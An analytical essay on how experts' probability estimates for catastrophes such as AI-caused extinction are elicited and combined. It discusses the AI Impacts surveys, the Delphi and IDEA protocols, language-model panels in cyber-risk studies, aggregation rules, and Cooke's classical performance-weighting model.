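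An employee of the institute, writing in a personal capacity, said that the size of the effect had surprised the team. The employee expected a smaller effect among the tournament's participants, because most of the experts had already formed considered views and superforecasters (generalists with a record of accurate short-range forecasts) are used to probabilities. That is plausible, but even a much smaller effect would matter. The tournament's median superforecaster gave extinction by 2100 a 1% chance, and a shift of three orders of magnitude would make that one in 100,000. Organisers can reduce the danger by asking for both formats and showing each expert the conversion before the expert settles on a number.

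### The AI Impacts surveys

Katja Grace led the AI Impacts surveys of 2016, 2022, 2023 and 2024, and wrote AI Impacts' *FAQ* to answer what she sees as misunderstandings of the surveys' method. Grace, Stewart and colleagues (2024) published the 2023 results. The latest survey, from December 2024, was not published until September 2026, and the Hungarian news site Portfolio summarised it in *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026). Respondents have received several versions of the question about catastrophe.

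| Survey | What respondents had to judge | Answers |
|---|---|---|
| 2023 | Extinction or similar disempowerment from AI, no date | Median 5%, mean 16.2% |
| 2023 | The same, within 100 years | Median 5% |
| 2023 | How good or bad machines that outperform people at every task would be | 38% of respondents gave "extremely bad" outcomes at least 10% |
| 2024 | Extinction or similar disempowerment from AI, no date | Median 10%, mean 18.3% |
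| 2024 | Three versions combined | 51% gave at least 10%, 26% gave at least 25% |

News reports sometimes confuse the median with the mean. IFLScience's *Many Artificial Intelligence Researchers Think There's A Chance AI Could Destroy Humanity* calls the 5% a mean, but it was the median. The mean was more than three times as high because a minority gave very large probabilities.

In the 2023 survey, between 41% and 51% of respondents gave a probability of at least 10% when the question named extinction or disempowerment. Only 38% gave at least 10% to an "extremely bad" outcome when asked how good or bad the effects of AI would be. That category was broader, with extinction as only an example, so the share should if anything have been higher. Asking for the probability of one named disaster apparently raises the answer. Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* raises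 a similar objection, that this kind of framing promotes the idea it is supposed to measure. The objection is partly right, but framing can't explain most of the concern, because 38% is still a large share.

Portfolio also reports a separate study that put an open question to more than 4,000 AI researchers. Only 3% named existential risk as their main concern. This is consistent with AI Impacts' results, because a researcher can think extinction is 10% likely and still worry more about something that is already happening.

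Wording moved the dates even further. In 2024, respondents thought machines would have a 50% chance of doing every task better and more cheaply than people by 2042, and a 50% chance of automating every occupation by 2098. Occupations consist of tasks, so it is hard to see why machines that are better and cheaper at every task would need another 56 years to automate every occupation. Grace's team does not know why the gap is so large. The forum post *AI Impacts 2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* explains that different respondents received the two questions in the previous survey, so individuals may not have been inconsistent. The gap matters for estimates of extinction by 2100 because the dangerous period before then lasts 58 years with the earlier date and two years with the later one.

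The median for the undated question doubled from 5% to 10% between 2023 and 2024. AI Impacts' *2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2023) describes almost all of that year's questions as identical to those of 2016 and 2022, so the surveys are meant to be comparable. A small change in opinion could have doubled the median, because people tend to answer in round numbers. The median can jump from 5% to 10% when the share of respondents giving 10% or more rises from slightly under half to slightly over half. The mean rose by only about two percentage points.

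The shares reported in Portfolio are consistent with the median of 10% and upper quartile of 25% that Hanania relayed for this survey, but they are not enough to confirm his lower quartile of 1%.

### Who is an expert on extinction?

For its 2024 survey, AI Impacts emailed invitations to 19,874 addresses of people who had published at six leading AI venues in 2023. It received 2,052 replies, a response rate of about 10%, and analysed 1,580 of them after excluding people it had invited by mistake. A commenter on *Survey of 2,778 AI authors*, a forum post about the 2023 survey, put that survey's response rate at 15%.

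A low response rate distorts the result only if people who answer have different views from those who don't. At the extreme, if everyone who ignored the 2024 question thought the risk negligible, the share of invited researchers giving at least 10% would be about 4% instead of 51%. Nobody has reason to believe that, and in 2023 AI Impacts found that most of the groups it compared had responded at similar rates. However, such a check can't cover how worried people were before opening the email, because the organisers have no way to look that up.

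The same commenter also points out that AI Impacts chose the respondents for their work in machine learning, not for knowledge of risk, and that few of them had thought at length about AI's long-term effects. They may know better than anyone what current systems can do, but predicting whether a society would notice a dangerous system in time and shut it down requires different knowledge.

People who study existential risk full-time have probably thought harder about it than others have, but someone who considers the risk negligible is unlikely to choose that career. Superforecasters have demonstrated their accuracy mostly on questions that resolve within two years. Epidemiologists understand outbreaks, but none they have studied caused human extinction. It helps to divide the event into parts and ask each specialist only about the part they know. For an engineered pandemic, a virologist could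 estimate how well the virus spreads, and a logistics specialist could estimate how long food deliveries would continue. No profession has experience with whether the survivors could recover, but someone would still have to judge it.

People who agree to join a forecasting project may be unusual, whoever the organisers invite. For the Forecasting Research Institute's 2022 tournament, two analysts used applicants' publications and work history to decide who counted as an expert, and a third settled disagreements. About 42% of the experts had attended a meetup of effective altruism, a movement that treats AI as a major threat to humanity, compared with 9% of the superforecasters. The dropout rate was 51% among experts and 19% among superforecasters. A commenter suggested that experts who join such a project and stay are unusually open to strange ideas, and therefore more likely to accept arguments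 for high risk. To test this, the institute could recruit busy academics from unrelated fields and see whether those who accept also give high estimates. The experts put the chance of extinction at 6% and the superforecasters put it at 1%, but until someone runs such a test, it is only a guess that the difference is partly due to which experts took part.

In a more extreme comparison, the audience at a Harvard University event gave a mean of 50.5% before the event to a question adapted from AI Impacts', compared with the AI researchers' 16.2%. Self-selection may explain part of the 34-point gap, since the audience had chosen to attend, but nobody can tell how much. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) lists other possible reasons: the organisers had added the word "unimpeded" to the question, offered ranges instead of a free choice of number, and asked more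 than two years later.

Where experts work can also affect a panel's estimates. Palisade Research, a nonprofit, filmed interviews with current and former employees of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic, and had released twelve of them when the Czech technology site SMARTmania described the series in *Šance na vyhynutí lidstva existuje, tvrdí bývalý výzkumník velkých AI laboratoří*. Geoffrey Irving, who has worked for two of the companies, put the chance of extinction at about half. Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind put it at 10% or more. Palisade acknowledges that it approached people through its own contacts, that those with something to say were more likely to agree, and that members of safety teams are overrepresented. This is a reasonable way to find interviewees, but an average of their answers would not represent the opinion of AI company staff.

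A salary could bias an estimate in either direction. An employee might play down a danger that could bring regulation, or exaggerate it to make the product sound powerful. Mary Phuong of Google DeepMind, asked about marketing, told viewers to be suspicious of her because a laboratory pays her. Companies also lose the opinions of people who resign. Nanda said he would leave if he didn't believe that his work directly reduced the risks, so colleagues who reached the opposite conclusion may already have gone.

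It is better to invite company staff than to exclude them, because some have used systems that nobody outside has seen. AI Impacts' sample probably contains too few of them already, since the leading companies now publish less at the venues AI Impacts draws its list from. Survey organizers should disclose who pays these respondents, recalculate the result without each employer's staff in turn, and tell readers if leaving out one company changes it a lot.

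### From the evidence file to the final estimate

Once the panel is complete, the organisers send everyone the same briefing, because experts who start from different accident rates may appear to disagree about a danger when they have only read different reports. But whoever writes the briefing can steer the panel. In the influenza dispute, a briefing by Fouchier might have begun with the absence of virus infections in the American records, and one by Lipsitch and Inglesby with the four infections of laboratory workers. If both sides check the briefing before the panel sees it, neither can set the starting point alone.

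The experts then answer privately, so that the most senior or most confident person doesn't set the range for everyone else. They also write down their reasons, because otherwise the organisers can't distinguish someone who has unusual evidence from someone who has misread the question.

Researchers at RAND, an American research organisation, developed the Delphi method in the 1950s. A facilitator collects the experts' estimates and circulates an anonymous summary of where the panel agrees, where it disagrees and how the outliers reasoned. The experts then revise their answers, and the process repeats until the answers converge. Lorenz and Fritz (2026) report in *Scalable Delphi* that a three-round study usually takes three to four months and that experts may charge several hundred dollars an hour. Several hundred experts worked for years on one assessment of five American nuclear power plants.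 Organisers still use the method for AI, as in a three-round study of catastrophic risks with 272 experts in late 2025.

Anonymity protects people from pressure to agree with a famous colleague, but written summaries clear up misunderstandings slowly. Convergence is also ambiguous. Experts may move towards the middle because they have learned something or because they are tired of defending an unusual answer.

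The IDEA protocol (investigate, discuss, estimate, aggregate) is a modified Delphi. The experts investigate the question and answer it alone. They then discuss one another's estimates and reasons directly, with a facilitator, and each privately makes a second and final estimate. The organisers combine the final estimates by formula. Since the process stops after two rounds, the experts don't have to reach agreement. Murray and colleagues note in their paper on modelling AI risk that environmental risk assessors and political scientists have also used the protocol.

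Several participants in the 2022 tournament, which relied on written comments, wanted more direct discussion. One recalled often waiting more than a week for feedback, forgetting the topic in the meantime and having to rely on notes. Another wanted to set up calls to find out exactly where people disagreed. Few participants changed their minds, even though the institute paid them for being persuasive. Live discussion might have changed more minds, but those changes would not necessarily have been improvements.

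IDEA also changes what each expert has to provide. For every quantity there are four questions:

1. What is the lowest plausible value?
2. What is the highest plausible value?
3. What is your best guess?
4. How confident are you that the true value lies between your lowest and highest?

An expert might estimate that 35% of attacks on a certain kind of network succeed, and be 70% confident that the true share is between 20% and 60%. An analyst has to widen this range before comparing it with a colleague's 90% range. The usual alternative is to ask every expert for a 90% range. The developers of IDEA prefer to let experts choose a range and then say how confident they are in it, because they think this reduces systematic errors in stated confidence.

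The fourth question makes sense for the share of attacks that succeed, which somebody could in principle count, but it is harder to interpret for extinction, which has no such frequency. An expert who gives extinction a range of 1% to 10% is better understood as saying how far their estimate might move after more evidence or reflection. Organisers should explain which meaning they intend, or the panel's ranges won't be comparable.

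### Nine experts on ransomware

In December 2025, Murray, Quarks and colleagues published a detailed example of IDEA in *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse*. To estimate how much more damage cybercriminals could do with AI, they built nine attack scenarios and put one of them to human experts. In that scenario, moderately skilled criminals break into a small company through a weakness in its internet-facing software, steal its data, encrypt its files and demand a ransom.

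The team approached 43 cybersecurity experts, and nine accepted. It calls them a convenience sample, meaning it chose suitable people who were available. The experts estimated ten risk factors, from the number of criminal groups to the damage. For each factor, they received a baseline, which was its estimated value when AI gives attackers no significant help. They also received five descriptions of a more capable AI system, each giving the hardest task the system could solve in a standard set of hacking problems. They had to assume that attackers could use the system without restriction.

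Each expert had to estimate ten factors at five capability levels, giving four numbers and a written reason for each of the 50 combinations, or 200 numbers per round. The team had already left out steps that succeed at least 85% of the time without AI, but the whole panel would still have produced 3,600 numbers if nobody skipped any. Superforecasters ran an online workshop between the two rounds.

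With so many questions, some answers were odd. One expert gave a value that was a third of the baseline for a factor that the AI was supposed to increase. Another gave the same answer at all five capability levels. The experts disagreed much more about quantities, such as the number of attackers, than about probabilities, and they disagreed even more when the AI was more capable. This is partly because a probability can't exceed 100%, a limit that doesn't apply to the number of attackers.

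Murray and colleagues also checked whether experts whose best guesses were far from the group's average gave wider ranges. The nine experts' rank correlations ran from 0.08 to 0.8, with a mean of 0.38, where 1 would be a perfect match. Some experts were therefore far from their colleagues without being any less sure. This doesn't show who was right, since the whole group could have been wrong.

To simulate total damage, the team fitted a curve to each set of answers and drew from one expert's curves at a time. For quantities, it used a distribution with mean

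μ = (*a* + 4*m* + *b*)/6,

where *m* is the best guess and *a* and *b* are the limits of the fitted curve. If an expert's best guess is 200 attackers and the limits are 100 and 900, the mean is 300. Multiplying the experts' best guesses would therefore underestimate the average damage whenever the high values stretch further than the low ones. In the results, the panel's mean damage was higher than three-quarters of the simulated outcomes. A few very bad cases had pulled it up.

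The study supports the claim that these nine people, given this scenario and these assumptions, expected more capable AI to increase the damage from ransomware and disagreed most about the number and size of attacks. That is useful for deciding what to measure next. It doesn't show what cybersecurity experts in general believe, because 34 of the 43 didn't take part and the list wasn't drawn at random. The answers also aren't forecasts, since they have no date and depend on what attackers can use. Murray and colleagues advise against using the exact numbers for decisions. Their estimates for the other eight scenarios came from language models instead of experts.

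### Language models on the panel

The team used language models because the nine scenarios needed thousands of estimates. It asked Claude Sonnet 4.5, an Anthropic model, to answer in the role of five security specialists, and one human expert reviewed the results for implausible values. On the ransomware scenario, which also had human answers, the model's probabilities were within 6% of the experts' on average. But its estimates of quantities were up to 70% lower, and the humans predicted much larger increases in total damage, in some cases more than ten times as large as the model's. The model sometimes gave a smaller increase for an AI system that could solve a harder task, although by definition that system could solve the easier tasks too.

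Lorenz and Fritz automated the procedure. Five copies of a language model, each assigned a different professional role, give estimates and reasons, another copy summarises them anonymously, and the panel revises its estimates. Because nobody knows the true values of most quantities in a risk model, they began with something they could check. They took published success rates of AI agents on three sets of hacking problems, hid one agent's result, showed the panel the other results and asked it to estimate the missing one. Estimates from two commercial models, GPT-5.1 and Claude Opus 4.1, were off by about five or six percentage points on average, compared with 12 to 20 for an average of the visible results. When Lorenz and Fritz hid the names of the agents and the problem sets, this advantage disappeared, which suggests that it came from the models' prior information about the agents.

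They then repeated three studies with human panels.

| Study | Where the models came close | Where they diverged |
|---|---|---|
| Writing malware with AI help | GPT-5.1 differed from one human panel by 5.0 points on average | Claude Opus 4.1 differed from it by 12.8 points, and a second human panel by 16.6 |
| Ransomware | Medians for probabilities | Numbers of attackers and attempts |
| Sea-level rise from melting ice sheets | Uncertainty grew with time and warming | For 2050 with strong warming, both models gave about 65 mm and the humans 120 mm |

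One disagreement came from the wording of the question. The briefing for the ransomware study gave the share of victims who pay (30%) and the amount paid by those who do ($550,000). Most of the simulated experts multiplied the two and started from $165,000, although the question was about the amount paid when a victim does pay. Lorenz and Fritz found the mistake in the models' written reasoning and reworded the question more precisely, after which GPT-5.1 stayed within 6% of the human median. Organisers can rarely reconvene a human panel to correct a question.

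A simulated panel can agree with human experts and still be wrong, because the experts may be wrong. In the malware study, the two human panels disagreed with each other more than either model disagreed with the first panel. Evidence can also change after the experts answer. When Lorenz and Fritz gave GPT-5.1 ice-sheet observations from after the human study, its medians fell by 11% to 28%, and its estimate for 2050 moved even further from the experts'. If the new observations are sound, the new 2050 estimate may be better than the old one.

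Agreement between the simulated experts is even weaker evidence. In the first round of the ransomware study, estimates from different roles on the same model differed by an average of 2.4 percentage points, and those from the same role on different models by 4.8. After discussion, the gap between roles fell to 0.5 points, while the gap between models barely changed. The five roles had converged without any new information about ransomware. Organisers who use such panels should therefore run several base models and report the spread of estimates before discussion. They also shouldn't rely on the models' own ranges, which contained the true value in only 39% to 80% of the benchmark tests.

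Existential risk has no equivalent of a hidden benchmark score for checking the models' estimates. Kauk (2026), in *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%*, asked 241 language models from 33 developers AI Impacts' undated question, word for word. The median estimate was 10%, and the middle 90% of estimates ranged from 3.5% to 15.8%. Among researchers who answered the same question in 2023, the middle 90% ranged from 0% to 70%.

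The models' agreement is less impressive than the same agreement among 241 people who had studied the evidence separately, because the models learned from much the same text, which may include the survey and its results. They mentioned surveys, experts or forecasters in 18% of their explanations, and may have relied on them in others. Giving the models more time to reason hardly changed their estimates, as one would expect if they were mostly repeating a familiar figure. But Kauk found that more expensive models gave higher estimates, from about 7% for the cheapest to 13% for the most expensive, so the answers are not all copies of one number. He suggests training a model without published estimates to see whether its answer changes.

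## Combining experts' answers and weighting them by tested performance

Once the experts have given their final answers, someone has to decide whether to turn them into one number, and how. Suppose five people put the probability of a catastrophe this century at 0.01%, 0.1%, 1%, 10% and 50%. Three common rules give these results:

| Rule | All five | Without the 50% | Without the 0.01% |
|---|---|---|---|
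| Mean | 12.2% | 2.8% | 15.3% |
| Median | 1% | 0.55% | 5.5% |
| Geometric mean of odds | 1.0% | 0.32% | 3.2% |

To get the geometric mean of odds, an analyst converts each probability *p* into odds, *p*/(1 − *p*), multiplies the five odds together, takes the fifth root, and converts the result back into a probability. Here the result is close to the median because the answers are almost evenly spaced in factors of ten.

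The mean is twelve times the other two results, although all three combine the same opinions. Removing one expert also changes every row, which matters for panels like the 2022 tournament's, where half the experts dropped out.

### What each rule assumes

The mean suits a decision-maker who thinks one of the five experts is right but has no idea which. Each expert then has a one-in-five chance of being right, so the overall probability is the average of their answers. The 50% answer alone contributes 10 of the 12.2 percentage points. However low the other four answers are, the mean can't fall below a fifth of the highest.

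The median depends only on the middle of the ranked answers, so it would stay at 1% whether the most worried expert said 2% or 99%. This protects the result from typing errors and from people who exaggerate to influence it, but it also discards that expert's warning if they know something the others don't.

The geometric mean of odds treats the gap between 0.01% and 0.1% as about as important as the gap between 1% and 10%. It makes most sense if the experts have seen the same evidence and disagree about how strong it is. It also fits Bayes' rule, because if all five experts learn something that doubles their odds, the combined odds double too. The arithmetic mean lacks this property, since averaging the five updated answers gives 17.4%, whereas updating the original average gives 21.8%. The geometric mean's weakness is that it is sensitive to very low answers. If the least worried expert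 said one in a billion instead of one in 10,000, the result would fall tenfold, to 0.1%, and if that expert said zero, the result would be zero whatever the others said.

None of these rules adds up separate pieces of evidence. Suppose two experts both start at 1%, and each finds a different, independent reason to move to 10%. Each reason multiplied the odds by 11, so someone who knew both would multiply them by 121 and reach 55%. All three rules give 10%. Organisers can't correct for this from the final numbers alone, so they need the experts' written reasons.

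An organiser who chooses how to combine the five answers after seeing them could report anything from 0.3% to 15% and defend the choice, because it can be reasonable to drop an outlier or to prefer one average to another. The organiser should therefore write down the rule, and the grounds for excluding anyone, before opening the answers.

Sometimes it is better not to combine the answers. Hanea, Hemming and Nane (2021), in *Uncertainty Quantification with Experts*, mention the case where rival schools of thought reach very different estimates. If half of a panel says 0.1% because it thinks people will always be able to switch AI systems off, and the other half says 50% because it thinks they won't, the mean is about 25%, which nobody on the panel believes. Readers learn more from the two figures and the disagreement behind them. A single number is useful as an input to a further calculation,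 but an analyst can instead run the calculation separately for each expert and show how far the results differ.

So far every expert has counted equally. The evidence is against giving the most eminent people more weight. Colson and Cooke (2018), in *Expert Elicitation*, cite a review of six panels in which experts' ratings of one another matched experience and publication records but not performance on test questions. They also report that weights based on citations can produce badly calibrated estimates.

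### How the classical model weights experts

In 1988 Roger Cooke, a mathematician at Delft University of Technology, and two colleagues proposed weighting experts by their answers to test questions. Analysts have since used his method, the classical model, to assess volcanic hazards on Montserrat, nuclear safety and food-borne disease. Experts answer the target questions, whose answers nobody knows yet, along with seed questions from their own field, whose answers the analyst knows or will know soon. They should be able to judge how uncertain they are about the seed questions, even if they don't know the exact answers.

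For each quantity, an expert states three values, or quantiles. The true value should have a 5% chance of lying below the first, a 50% chance of lying below the second and a 95% chance of lying below the third. The three quantiles create four bands with probabilities *p* = (0.05, 0.45, 0.45, 0.05). Once the analyst has the answers to the *N* seed questions, the next step is to find the share *s*ᵢ of true values in each band and measure how far these shares are from *p*:

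*D* = Σ *s*ᵢ ln(*s*ᵢ/*p*ᵢ),

where an empty band contributes zero. If the expert is perfectly calibrated and the questions are independent, 2*ND* roughly follows a χ² distribution with three degrees of freedom, which describes how large such deviations tend to be by chance. The statistical accuracy score is

*A* = P(χ²₃ ≥ 2*ND*).

This is approximately the probability that a perfectly calibrated expert would do at least this badly through bad luck. With ten seed questions, some possible results are:

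| True values in each band, lowest to highest | Accuracy score | Likely problem |
|---|---|---|
| 1, 4, 4, 1 | 0.83 | None visible |
| 0, 5, 5, 0 | 0.55 | Ranges perhaps slightly too wide |
| 0, 0, 9, 1 | 0.003 | Estimates consistently too low |
| 3, 2, 2, 3 | 0.002 | Ranges much too narrow |

In the top row, *D* is 0.2 × ln 2 + 0.8 × ln(0.4/0.45), or 0.044, so 2*ND* is 0.89. Chance would produce a deviation at least that large 83% of the time. In the bottom row, *D* is 0.75 and 2*ND* is 15. Chance would produce a deviation at least that large about once in 550 tries.

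A low score is strong evidence of a problem, stronger than a high score is of skill. The top row has the highest score possible with ten questions, even though two of its ten true values lie outside ranges that should miss only one in ten. An expert whose "90%" ranges contain the true value only 80% of the time could easily get this result.

An expert can also get a respectable accuracy score by giving very wide ranges, so the model has an information score that rewards narrow ones. For each question, the analyst sets a background range that includes every expert's quantiles and the true value, if known, and extends it by 10% at each end. If *r*ᵢ is the share of the background range that lies in an expert's band *i*, the information for that question is

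Σ *p*ᵢ ln(*p*ᵢ/*r*ᵢ).

The expert's information score, *K*, is the average of their scores on all the questions. If the background range for a question is 0 to 100, quantiles of 20, 50 and 80 give a score of 0.23, and quantiles of 40, 50 and 60 give 1.15. For quantities that vary by factors of ten, the analyst can use a logarithmic scale.

An expert's weight is proportional to *A* × *K* if *A* reaches a cut-off, and is zero otherwise. To choose the cut-off, the analyst tries several values. For each value, the analyst combines the remaining experts' answers and scores the combination on the seed questions as if it were another expert. The analyst then uses the cut-off whose combination has the highest *A* × *K*. With a cut-off, experts also get their best expected score in the long run by stating what they believe.

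Suppose a cautious expert has the result in the top row and an information score of 0.23, while a confident colleague has the result in the bottom row and an information score of 1.15. Their combined scores are 0.19 and 0.002, so the cautious expert would get 99% of the weight, or all of it if the cut-off excluded the colleague. In practice, information scores within a panel differ by a factor of about three, but accuracy scores often differ by factors of thousands, so narrow ranges can't make up for poor accuracy. A variant called item weights recalculates *K* for each question, so that experts get less weight on questions where they admit to knowing less.

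The analyst then uses the weights to average the experts' whole distributions. Averaging their quantiles is easier and common, but it can produce a range that no expert believes. If one expert's 90% range is 0 to 1 and another's is 10 to 11, averaging the ends gives 5 to 6. *Expert forecasting with and without uncertainty quantification and weighting* (Cooke, Marti and Mazzuchi, 2020) describes a panel of 48 experts who estimated how many of 11,277 samples of ground beef had tested positive for salmonella. The true number was 200. The average of the experts' medians was 533, while the medians of their combined distributions were close to 200, with or without performance weights.

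The model can separate experts sharply, as it did in a study of the Great Lakes described by Colson and Cooke. Nine specialists estimated how much damage species introduced by ships had done to fishing and water supplies. They were tested on 13 seed questions about figures for 2006 that government agencies had not yet released, such as the weight of fish landed. The best accuracy score was 0.45, and the expert with the highest information score had the worst, around one in a billion. Seven experts got no weight, and the other two got 65% and 35%. The weighted combination scored 0.93 for accuracy, compared with 0.04 when all nine counted equally. The median damage estimates were similar either way, but equal weighting made the 90% ranges about a third wider.

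### In-sample and cross-validated results

Colson and Cooke (2017), in *Cross validation for the classical model of structured expert judgment*, assembled 33 professional studies from 2006 to March 2015. The experts in them did poorly. Colson and Cooke (2018) count 233 of 320 with an accuracy score below 0.05, the usual threshold for rejecting a statistical hypothesis (another tally of the same data gives 227). About a third scored below 0.0001. Most panels had at least one expert above 0.05, but about a fifth had none. These were established specialists answering questions from their own fields, so there is little reason to assume that specialists in existential risk, who rarely take such tests, would do better.

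To find out whether the weights help, an analyst can score the weighted combination on the same seed questions that determined the weights. This in-sample test overstates the method's performance, because the analyst chose the weights to do well on those questions. Scoring the combination against the actual values of the target quantities would be a much better test, but those values rarely become available. They did for only two of the 45 earlier studies and none of the 33 newer ones.

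Cross-validation is a compromise that tests the experts' combined answers on seed questions not used to set the weights. With ten seed questions, the analyst sets the weights using eight, scores the combined answers on the other two, and repeats this for all 45 ways of choosing the two. Colson and Cooke recommend this 80–20 split because weights based on fewer questions are unstable, though it leaves very few questions for each test.

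| Performance weights against equal weights, 33 studies | In-sample | Cross-validated |
|---|---|---|
| Studies in which performance weights had the better combined score | 32 | 26 |
| Typical ratio of the two combined scores | 3.4 | 1.4 |

If the two ways of weighting were equally good, performance weights would do better in 26 or more of 33 comparisons only about one time in a thousand. The advantage is therefore probably real, but it shrinks a lot on questions that weren't used to set the weights. Cooke, Marti and Mazzuchi later extended the comparison to 49 studies, including most of the earlier ones, and performance weights did better in 42.

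The combined score, *A* × *K*, trades accuracy against information. In the larger set, the average cross-validated accuracy score was 0.43 with performance weights and 0.54 with equal weights. Both are acceptable, since a perfectly calibrated source would average 0.5. Performance weights had the higher combined score because they gave narrower ranges, and doubling the information makes up for halving the accuracy. That trade-off may be right for someone estimating next year's fish catch, but a government preparing for a catastrophe might prefer a range that is too wide to one that leaves out the worst case.

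Cooke and colleagues claim more accurate single best estimates as well as narrower ranges. The simple average of the experts' medians typically had 1.65 times the error of the performance-weighted distribution's median, and 1.46 times the error of the equally weighted distribution's median. Most of the improvement therefore came from asking for ranges and combining whole distributions, which requires no seed questions. Adding performance weights reduced the remaining error by only about 12%.

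The model also doesn't help every panel. In a study labelled San Diego, performance weights won in-sample but lost in cross-validation at every split that Colson and Cooke tried. They found that the number of experts, the number of seed questions and the interview format hardly predicted success. The accuracy of the best expert mattered most, but organisers can't know that before they run the test.

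Much of this evidence comes from people who use the method professionally. Cooke invented it and co-wrote all three papers, and analysts trained in it chose the seed questions. That doesn't make the results wrong. Cooke has published the data so that others can repeat the comparisons, but the outsiders who did so judged the method less favorably.

### The critics and the replies

Robert Clemen, a decision analyst, was the first to ask whether the weights work on new questions. He removed one seed question at a time, recalculated the weights and tested them on the removed question. Performance weights did better in nine of the 14 studies he examined. If there were no difference, they would do better in nine or more about 21% of the time, so this was not persuasive evidence for the model. Shi-Woei Lin and Chih-Hsing Cheng found a significant advantage for performance weights in an analysis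 of 28 studies, but it was no longer significant when they extended the analysis to 40.

Cooke replied that removing one question at a time is biased against performance weights, because each removal shifts weight towards the expert who did worse on the removed question. In his example, one expert gives a coin an 80% chance of heads and another gives it 20%. After five heads and five tails, they have done equally well and deserve equal weight, which gives tails a combined probability of 50%. If the analyst removes one tail, the first expert seems to have done better and gets four times the weight of the second. The combined probability of tails falls to 32%, and the analyst then tests it against the removed tail.

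The bias is real, but the example exaggerates it because its two experts are equally bad. If one expert is clearly better, removing one question barely changes the weights. The same bias also affects the 80–20 splits, so if the bias is large, Colson and Cooke's 26 wins understate the advantage of performance weights. Colson and Cooke separately object that some of Lin and Cheng's scores differ substantially from the published scores for the same studies.

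*Forecasts or fortune-telling* (Rae and Alexander, 2017) summarises a dispute over what the seed questions measure. Fergus Bolger and Gene Rowe argue that the seed score mostly measures skill at expressing uncertainty. They say that someone who knows little but gives suitably wide ranges can outrank an overconfident specialist, and they see no reason to expect this person to do better on the target questions. Cooke answers that the weights are meant to reward calibration, not closeness to the truth, and he sees no reason why good calibration should disappear on the target questions.

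Cooke's own early research supports the critics on one point. It found that experts' performance on general-knowledge questions, such as the population of Venice, did not predict their performance in their own field. Cooke concludes that seed questions must come from the experts' field. But the finding also shows that calibration can fail to carry over from one subject to another, so analysts need evidence that experts who are well calibrated on the seed questions are also well calibrated on the target questions.

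Cooke and colleagues later tested whether experts' scores differ only by luck. If they do, shuffling the answers to each question among a panel's members should leave the best score and the spread of scores about the same. Across their 49 studies, they found that chance would produce the original differences less than once in a million times. Some experts are therefore better calibrated than others across a set of seed questions. This makes the weights more credible for similar questions, but not for questions of a different kind.

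Hanea and Nane (2021), in *An In-Depth Perspective on the Classical Model*, mention two studies in which people who were good at giving quantiles for separate quantities tended to be worse at judging how the quantities depended on each other. Hanea and Nane favour the classical model but recommend asking seed questions in exactly the same format as the target questions. Estimates built from a chain of events rely heavily on judgments of dependence, so good scores on separate quantities don't show that an expert can combine the events into one estimate.

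### Seed questions for extinction

The classical model's format doesn't suit a panel on extinction, because it tests ranges for quantities and extinction either happens or doesn't. Analysts could use yes-or-no seed questions and Brier scores instead. Cooke objects that adding up Brier scores can hide poor calibration. Someone who gives a coin a 50% chance of heads scores 0.25 on every toss, whether it lands heads 50 or 100 times out of 100. The objection is weaker when the aim is to compare experts, because a colleague who had noticed that the coin always lands heads would get a much better score. The bigger difficulty is that yes-or-no questions with answers near 50% resemble the question of extinction no more than questions about quantities do.

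The subject matter is another obstacle. Hanea and Nane prefer seed questions that ask for a prediction about the target subject itself. Questions about the past, or about a neighbouring subject, are acceptable, and they call questions that are both a last resort. In one study, analysts wanted to know how a parasite would affect a species of oyster it had only recently reached. They had no data on that combination, so they asked about the same parasite in another oyster and about a related parasite in the same oyster. Extinction has no such close relatives. Its seed questions have to come from neighbouring subjects, and for most hazards these are not very near. The following questions are invented examples:

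| Hazard | Possible seed question | What it leaves untested |
|---|---|---|
| Laboratory-made pandemic | How many infections of laboratory workers will a national regulator report for next year? | Whether an outbreak could kill everyone |
| Nuclear war | How many missile tests will a named country carry out next year? | Whether leaders would stop a crisis from escalating |
| Asteroid impact | How many asteroids will astronomers see pass inside the Moon's orbit next year? | Whether survivors could feed themselves |
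| AI | How much money will a named police agency say that people lost to AI-assisted fraud next year? | Whether people could permanently lose control of AI systems |

These questions could identify experts who are reliable about laboratory accidents or asteroid counts. That is useful for the early steps of a chain, which involve quantities that somebody could eventually measure. In the influenza dispute, a panel could have estimated the share of exposures that go unnoticed, with each member weighted by how accurately they had estimated other laboratory accident rates. The case for weighting is much weaker for the later steps. Rae and Alexander argue that every form of forecasting expertise is weakest when there is little relevant history and the causes are poorly understood, which is true of almost everything in the right-hand column.

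Colson and Cooke warn that reviewers will reject the weights if they don't believe the seed questions are a fair guide to the target. An organiser can test this before the panel meets by considering whether a reader would put more trust in the extinction estimate of someone who did well on the questions about fraud than in that of someone who did badly. If not, the questions are not worth asking.

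Small probabilities cause a further problem, because the model tests experts on quantiles between 5% and 95%. Suppose two experts both think there is a 5% chance that the worst pandemic of this century will kill more than 100 million people. One puts the chance of eight billion deaths at 1%, and the other puts it at one in a million. If their quantiles also match on the seed questions, they will receive identical scores, although their estimates of the chance of extinction differ by a factor of 10,000.

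Testing the extremes directly would take far too many questions. An expert might give upper limits that the true value should exceed only once in 1,000 times, but be so overconfident that it exceeds them once in 100 times. An analyst would need 299 seed questions to have a 95% chance of seeing this happen even once. A single case would still be weak evidence of overconfidence, because an expert whose limits were correct would have a 26% chance of at least one in the same test. None of the 33 studies had more than 17 seed questions.

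The model also fills in the extremes by a fixed rule, spreading the top 5% of an expert's probability between the 95% quantile and the end of the background range. If the highest figure from any expert on the pandemic question were two billion deaths and the lowest were close to zero, the range would end at about 2.2 billion. The combined distribution would then give the death of all eight billion people a probability of zero, even if every expert on the panel thought it possible. An analyst could extend the range, but the probability of extinction would then depend on how far they extended it. To avoid this, organisers have to ask experts directly for the probability of extinction, and they can't use the accuracy score to tell whose answer to trust.

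Even with suitable questions, the weights might be too unstable for a panel that disagrees as widely as the five experts at the start of this section. Removing one seed question can change an expert's accuracy score by a factor of three or more. In 13 of the 33 studies, item weights gave one expert all the weight. If that happened with these five, the panel's estimate could be anywhere from 0.01% to 50%, depending on who had done best on ten questions about next year's statistics. Organisers who use performance weights for existential risk should therefore publish the equally weighted result and the individual answers alongside the weighted result.

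## What scored forecasts can and cannot show about extinction

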